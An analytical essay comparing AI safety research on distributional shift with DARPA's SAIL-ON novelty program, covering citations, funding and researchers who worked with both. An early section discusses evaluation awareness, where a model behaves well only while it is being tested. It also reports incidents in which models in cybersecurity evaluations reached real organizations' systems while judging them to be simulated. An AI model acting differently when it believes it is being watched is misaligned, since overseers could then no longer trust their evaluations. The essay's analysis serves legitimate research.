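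The testers would underestimate the problem almost fivefold. If the model could only guess which was which, both rates would be 5.5% and the test would be accurate. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 1.9% rate more precisely.

This is a distributional shift between testing and use. Testers can use importance weighting, which here means giving more weight to tests that look exactly like real use, but it fails when there are no such tests, as it did for sandstorms.

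The usual concern about novelty is that a system will fail to notice it, but evaluation awareness also makes noticing it a concern. Amodei and colleagues and DARPA both wanted systems that notice a change in their conditions and ask for help. The same ability could let a system behave well only while somebody is testing it.

Testers can make their tests more realistic, but a model may then mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which its Claude models reached the real systems of three organizations. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet available. The models differed in whether they recognized that conditions were real:

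| Model | Runs | Did it recognize that conditions were real? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Eventually, in all four, though in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It considered the possibility early on, then decided that it was in a simulation and never revisited this |
| Internal research model | 1 | Not for most of the run, but later it concluded that the target was real |

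Anthropic acknowledges that six runs are too few to compare the models, and the runs also involved different exercises. The oldest of the three models recognized real conditions in every run, so the table contains no evidence that newer models are better at this. The evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not include everything that influenced them. The models were also given false instructions, so the people who set up the tests are partly to blame for the confusion.

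The internal model changed its assessment when it found that the target was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise. Mythos 5 also had evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. It did not recognize the authorities that had issued the security certificates on its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. A language model's training data end some time before people use it, so it can mistake a current date for a false one. Mythos 5 detected novelty but attributed it to a simulation, when the cause may have been the age of its training data.

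## Evidence of influence between the two communities

The two communities worried about similar failures, but they wanted a machine in trouble to behave differently. This table compares the 2016 agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with SAIL-ON, DARPA's program on novelty:

| | *Concrete Problems* (2016) | SAIL-ON (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the change | Data in use differ from the training data | An assumption about agents, the environment or their interactions turns out to be false |
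| Failure feared | The system makes mistakes while confident that it is right | The system can no longer act effectively in a military operation |
| Desired response | Act cautiously or ask a person | Detect the change and adapt during the task |
| Measure of success | Accurate estimates of the system's own performance on new data | Correct and early detection, and recovery of task performance |

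### Asking for help or adapting alone

Amodei and colleagues hoped that a system would act conservatively or ask for human input when it knew it was doing badly. Holder and colleagues instead require an agent to recognize a change and adapt to it by itself, in real time.

These standards can rank two systems in opposite orders. Suppose a baseline program gets 90 of 100 cases right before a change. After the change, system A answers only 60 cases, gets 57 of them right and passes the other 40 to a person. System B answers all 100 and gets 75 right. SAIL-ON's novelty reaction performance divides an agent's score after the change by the baseline's score before it, so A gets 57/90, or 0.63, and B gets 75/90, or 0.83. But B makes 25 mistakes and A makes only three. If the person gets at least 19 of the 40 cases right, A and the person together also get more cases right than B.

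The result depends on how many points a request for help earns. In Scenario Zero, the Navy team's simulated strike mission, an agent that gave up without losses earned half a point. If A earned half a point each time it asked for help, it would score 77/90, or 0.86, and come out ahead.

Neither community took an extreme position. Amodei and colleagues recognized that a system may not have time to ask a human, and noted that a system that can estimate its performance on new data might then be able to adapt to that data. The Defense Sciences Office asked for systems that act "appropriately and effectively", which can sometimes mean withdrawing.

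They also treated adversaries differently. Amodei and colleagues limited their agenda to accidents and listed deliberate attacks on AI systems as a separate security problem. In SAIL-ON, an opponent's new behavior is one of the main kinds of novelty. Holder and colleagues add that attacks are becoming harder to anticipate because an adversary can use AI to search for weaknesses in other AI systems.

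### What the dates rule out

The Defense Sciences Office published its call for SAIL-ON on March 15, 2019, and DARPA announced CAML, its program on self-assessed competence, the same year. Amodei and colleagues published their agenda in mid-2016, so neither program can have inspired it, and any military work that did must be older.

Several pieces of military research might have influenced civilian work on distributional shift. Lincoln Laboratory tested a radar classifier on unknown vehicles in the 1990s, Brachman and Lemnios called for systems that know what they are doing in 2002, and DARPA held a workshop on self-aware computers in 2004. But *Concrete Problems* does not cite the radar papers, the 2002 article, or the workshop report. It cites a paper that John McCarthy co-wrote in 1969, but not the slides on self-aware systems that he prepared for DARPA.

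This gap is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because the same references also leave out civilian forerunners, including Chow's reject rule, Bishop's work on novelty detection, and the papers on open-set recognition by Scheirer, Bendale, Boult and their colleagues. The references may omit military work for the same reasons.

The agenda also contains evidence that Amodei and colleagues did not need a military source to learn of the problem. They write that some of them had personally seen speech recognizers trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident.

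### KWIK as a link

The best-documented link from military funding to the civilian agenda is KWIK, a framework in which a learner must be accurate or say "I don't know". Li and colleagues thanked the National Science Foundation and "DARPA TL", presumably DARPA's Transfer Learning program. Amodei and colleagues cited the 2011 version of their work twice. One citation appears in a list of seven papers from miscellaneous related areas. The other supports the point that if a model can represent the true rule, the main remaining worry is uncertainty from limited data.

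Neither citation adopts KWIK's definition or its algorithms. In 2016, civilian safety researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) examined KWIK more closely as a possible way to build a system that could recognize ambiguous cases. They explained why KWIK, which DARPA had helped to fund, fell short, and they did not adopt it.

It is less clear that DARPA's wishes shaped the idea. The title of the 2011 version calls KWIK a framework for "self-aware learning", which sounds like the DARPA workshop. But Li and colleagues described it as a combination of two older theories of learning:

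- In "probably approximately correct" learning, the learner must find a rule that is nearly right, with only a small probability of failure. It usually assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution.
- In mistake-bound learning, the inputs can arrive in any order, even the worst one for the learner, and the theory limits how many mistakes the learner makes.

KWIK takes its tolerance for small errors and rare failures from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, and takes from mistake-bound learning the practice of making no assumptions about the inputs. Both theories date from the 1980s. The 2008 and 2011 KWIK papers cite the founding work on both, but not Brachman and Lemnios's article or the workshop report. The "Chow" in the 2011 paper's references is C.-S. Chow, who wrote about the complexity of dynamic programming, not C. K. Chow of the reject rule, so a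 search by surname could suggest a false connection.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs is an example of a stronger link. It cites *Concrete Problems*, published the same year, shares its concern with such inputs, and reports a test much like the one *Concrete Problems* had proposed for speech, so influence is likely. Hendrycks and Gimpel added noise from places such as airports, trains and restaurants to recordings, which more than doubled a speech recognizer's errors. The recognizer's confidence separated clean from noisy recordings with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every kind of noise. The AUROC was 0.85 when Chinese speech replaced the noisy recordings.

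### Military and civilian work in each other's documents

*Concrete Problems* has a section on other communities that had thought about the safety of AI. It covers people who verify systems such as aircraft controls, people concerned about far more capable AI, and researchers in privacy, fairness and security, but names no defense community. It comes closest to military research when it mentions work to verify the federal aircraft collision-avoidance system. Under "abuse", it cites an open letter on autonomous weapons with more than 20,000 signatures, so at least in this section, the armed forces appear as a possible source of harm rather than of safety methods.

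The SAIL-ON call likewise names no work on AI safety in its account of earlier AI research. The closest it comes is crediting "a handful of researchers" for open-set classification. It says their methods could detect letters added to a collection of digits, or animal species missing from the training set, but could not deal with changes in environment, task, context or goals.

These examples are too common to be traced to particular papers. Hendrycks and Gimpel had tested a classifier of handwritten digits on printed characters, and Dietterich had described a program that had to reject unfamiliar creatures in streams, but other researchers had run similar tests. The passage shows that the office knew of academic work on unfamiliar classes, but not that it had read any of the safety literature.

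Holder and colleagues cite civilian safety research in their 2025 retrospective. Langosco and colleagues' paper on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, is one of four citations for the general statement that AI can fail where people adapt. Holder and colleagues make more use of *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, including Adam Gleave, who leads the AI safety group FAR.AI. The Go programs in that paper are vulnerable to "cyclic attacks", which Holder and colleagues treat as an example of novelty. In their view, an agent could detect the attack because it starts losing games, but would have little experience from which to work out a defense.

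The retrospective also cites a civilian paper, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, in support of SAIL-ON's firewall between agent designers and testers. The Defense Sciences Office had made the same complaint about self-designed tests in 2019 without naming a source, so the later citation cannot show where the office got the idea. The goal-misgeneralization paper could not have influenced the original plan for SAIL-ON, because it appeared two years after the call. The citations show that people from the program knew some of the civilian literature by 2025.

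### Who paid for the research

Defense money supported some of the work that civilian researchers later used. For example, Amodei and colleagues proposed a speech experiment that called for "a standard dataset", for which they cited *The Design for the Wall Street Journal-based CSR Corpus* (Paul and Baker, 1992). According to a footnote on that paper's first page, DARPA sponsored the work.

The acknowledgments of the main papers give this picture:

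| Work | Defense funders | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* speech collection (1992) | DARPA | None named |
| KWIK (2008) | DARPA | National Science Foundation |
| Open-set recognition (2013) | Office of Naval Research, Army | São Paulo Research Foundation, Microsoft |
| *Concrete Problems* (2016) | None named | Future of Life Institute, for one author |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline (2016) | None named | NVIDIA (hardware) |
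| Outlier exposure (2018) | None named | Future of Life Institute, NVIDIA (hardware) |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, supported *Concrete Problems* through a 2015 grant to Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six authors.

In this small group, defense agencies supported the older papers and the institute supported two of the three newer ones. One explanation is that safety researchers avoided the military. Another is that when the older papers were written, their authors had no safety grants to apply for and took money from the agencies that paid for much of American computer science. The table does not provide enough evidence to choose between these explanations. It also omits salaries, which matter because *Concrete Problems* had several authors who worked for Google.

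The open-set paper had the most mixed funding. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledged a grant from the Office of Naval Research to a group of universities and an Army contract under a program for small businesses. According to the award numbers, the grant dates from fiscal 2008 and the contract from fiscal 2012, both before the paper appeared in 2013. Agencies usually publish the topics on which small businesses can bid, so a military need could have led to the Army contract. But Scheirer and colleagues did not state the topic in their acknowledgment, and the paper's examples, such as fish and faces, are not specifically military.

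### A DARPA speech collection from 1992

The speech collection's designers had already planned for several kinds of change. DARPA's contractors wanted different things from the collection, but they all wanted to study models that work in any subject area and models that adapt to a new speaker. A committee with members from companies, universities and government designed the collection to meet these wishes.

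Paul and Baker planned for about 400 hours of speech, mostly from people reading *Wall Street Journal* articles aloud. The three recording sites produced about 80 hours for a pilot version. Paul and Baker also planned to record each speaker with several microphones at once and under varying levels of moderate noise. A researcher could train a recognizer on recordings from one microphone and test it on recordings from another, which is a small, deliberate distributional shift.

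The design also included "open" tests, in which speakers used words that the recognizer did not know. The 5,000 most common words made up 91.7% of the newspaper's text. If the remaining words were spread evenly, about 82% of 20-word sentences would contain at least one. The 20,000 most common words made up 97.8% of the text, which would lower that share to about 36%. Paul and Baker treated unknown words as a source of errors, while Scheirer and colleagues, 21 years later, made unknown classes the main problem.

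In another test, which resembles SAIL-ON's trials, the recognizer processes a sentence, receives a score, and then adjusts its models, with or without the correct text, before processing the next sentence. Paul and Baker wanted systems to adapt this way to changes in the speaker and the surroundings. DARPA was therefore funding tests of adaptation during use 27 years before SAIL-ON, although the designers knew which changes to expect.

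DARPA funded this collection of recordings without an obvious military need. The intended uses were dictation and spoken commands to databases, and the committee included people from IBM, AT&T and Dragon Systems, a maker of speech software. Amodei and colleagues needed a well-known set of recordings for training, which this collection provided, and they did not mention its tests of adaptation. Another standard collection would probably have served them as well, so the DARPA connection had little effect on their proposal.

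### Researchers who worked with both communities

Terrance Boult is the clearest personal link between academic research and SAIL-ON. He helped write the 2013 paper on open-set recognition, which had Navy and Army support. He was also the first author of *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2021). His coauthors included Lawrence Holder, who led a SAIL-ON team, and Roni Stern, who worked on the HYDRA planning agent. Boult and Walter Scheirer, the first author of the 2013 paper, later edited a book on the framework.

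Thomas Dietterich connects academic AI with the safety community. He co-wrote the outlier-exposure paper, which had safety funding from the Future of Life Institute. Its acknowledgments name no defense agency, but they cover only that paper. A professor with a large research group can have many grants at once, so Dietterich could still have had defense funding for other projects.

Percy Liang of Stanford University had a considerable influence on the 2016 agenda. It cites at least five works that he wrote or co-wrote, and discusses in some detail his paper with Jacob Steinhardt on estimating a model's error rate without labels. These citations show his intellectual contribution but not who funded it. Classifying him as a military or civilian researcher would require knowing which grants supported each paper, and he may well belong to both groups.

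Boult's career is persuasive evidence of influence because his subject changed along with his collaborators. He had worked on unknown classes of objects, and with SAIL-ON researchers he worked on a general theory of novelty. A shared grant or an old co-author would be much weaker evidence without any sign of a borrowed idea.

### From open-set recognition to SAIL-ON

Boult's earlier work had already partly addressed adapting to novelty as well as detecting it. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) formally defined a problem in which a system must continually detect new categories and add them to those it already recognizes. Bendale and Boult stressed that systems in practical use must run with little downtime, even for learning.

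Bendale and Boult's method, Nearest Non-Outlier, gives an image a score for each known category, and the score falls as the image's distance from that category grows. If all the scores are too low, the system treats the image as unknown. Suppose the score is 1 minus the distance, or zero if the distance is greater than 1. A photograph at a distance of 0.3 from "truck" scores 0.7 for that category. A photograph of a tractor, at a distance of 4 from every known category, scores zero for all of them. Given labelled examples of tractors, the system can add "tractor" as a category without relearning the others. Bendale and Boult tested the method on more than 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

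The 2014 paper used the phrase "open world" for a problem that includes both detection and learning, five years before the SAIL-ON call. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that researchers applied the phrase to previously unseen classes and out-of-distribution inputs before it acquired its broader meaning.

The following sequence is the best evidence of influence in either direction. Academic researchers, some with defense money, defined the problem of unknown classes. DARPA then credited work of this kind, pointed out that it did not cover changes in environments or goals, and required systems to handle those changes. Some of the same academics went on to build a broader theory with members of the program. Boult might have broadened his work anyway, but DARPA did state the need in its call for proposals before academic researchers changed what they studied. None of these steps involved the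 AI safety community.

Open-set recognition also reached military target recognition. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) applied it to programs that identify targets in data from various sensors. Armed forces and surveillance systems use such programs widely. Military engineers had long needed to handle unknown targets, and Lincoln Laboratory's classifier could already return "unknown" in the 1990s. The newer work took a general formulation of this task from computer vision.

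By 2025 the two groups were also publishing together. Holder and colleagues wrote their retrospective to introduce a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Four of the eight research papers it describes came from SAIL-ON teams. The others included work on public transport disrupted by disasters or epidemics, and a method for finding "unknown unknowns" in classification.

### Advice, test tools and autonomous weapons

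Ideas about reliable AI could also have reached the armed forces through official advice. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense, raised doubts about the reliability of deep learning in a 2017 report for the Defense Department. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, devoted a chapter of its final report to "justified confidence" in AI systems. One of the commissioners, Eric Horvitz, had used the phrase "open world" in his 2008 address to AI researchers.

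Both reports appeared after *Concrete Problems* and share its concern with reliability, but this is weak evidence that they drew on it. Defense engineers had demanded reliable equipment long before anyone wrote about AI safety. Horvitz's membership gave civilian AI researchers a channel to the commission, but he was a prominent computer scientist with many interests, so his presence alone does not show where any recommendation came from.

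Test software could provide more specific evidence. The Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) develops tools for testing AI models. If one of these tools calculates a measure from a civilian paper, the borrowing is visible in its code and documentation. Even then, the measure might come from general machine learning rather than safety research, since calibration and robustness to noise are standard subjects in both.

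The most direct contact between the two communities came in 2026, when Anthropic argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the first author of *Concrete Problems*, which had made an argument of the same form ten years earlier. Both held that a person should remain involved if a system can make mistakes without detecting them. SAIL-ON started from the same weakness but aimed to build agents that could cope without human help.

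This dispute shows that a leading safety researcher took his concerns to the military. However, it happened too late to have influenced the 2019 programs, and disagreeing about how to use a product is different from adopting a research method.

### Shared statistics and shared failures

In work on detecting unfamiliar inputs, the two communities share some references but seldom cite each other. This fits fairly well with what would be expected if both drew on common sources.

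One common source was *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's paper on "fooling" images. Bendale and Boult gave these images as a motivation for their 2016 work on open-set networks. *Concrete Problems*, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the outlier-exposure paper and Holder and colleagues' retrospective all cite the 2015 paper. The SAIL-ON call mentions the related weakness that changes too small for people to see can alter a network's answer. Researchers in both communities could learn about these failures from the same conferences without reading one another's work.

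Both communities also had access to much older ideas. *Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey that Boult co-wrote, notes that rejecting uncertain inputs and adding a "garbage" class for everything irrelevant both have a very long history in machine learning. The survey argues that neither method is sufficient, because an unknown input need not look uncertain to the system. Li, Lu and colleagues made a similar objection to many out-of-distribution detectors in 2025.

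Two methods from 2018 show how easily similar ideas can arise in separate groups. Hendrycks and colleagues developed outlier exposure, which trains a network to spread its probability evenly across all classes when it processes an unfamiliar example. Dhamija, Günther and Boult, in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trained networks on "negative" examples so as to maximize the entropy of their output on unknown inputs. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

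entropy = −[p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …]

With ten classes, a network's output has the highest possible entropy, 2.30, when each class gets a probability of 10%. If one class gets 99% and the others split the rest evenly, the entropy is only 0.08. Both methods therefore train the network to spread its probability evenly across the classes when an input is unknown. Dhamija and colleagues also changed the size of the network's internal signals to increase the separation between known and unknown inputs.

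Both groups also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of house numbers. Yet the outlier-exposure paper does not cite Dhamija and colleagues, or any of the earlier open-set papers by Scheirer, Bendale and Boult. All these researchers published openly and attended the same kinds of conferences. If two academic groups could miss each other's work, a similar lack of citations between a DARPA program and the safety community needs no special explanation.

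Common sources explain less of the two communities' work on adaptation. The section on distributional shift in *Concrete Problems* takes its methods mainly from statistics and economics. For example, estimating error rates from the agreement between several predictors goes back to Dawid and Skene's 1979 work on the error rates of human observers. Holder and colleagues list mostly different sources for open-world AI, including research on diagnosing faulty models, monitoring plans and automatically revising theories. The two lists share change detection and transfer learning, but little else.

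The two communities use the term "model repair" for different operations. Amodei and colleagues use it for altering a trained model to guarantee that it keeps a required safety property. HYDRA's repairs correct numbers in its model of the world, such as a missile's range.
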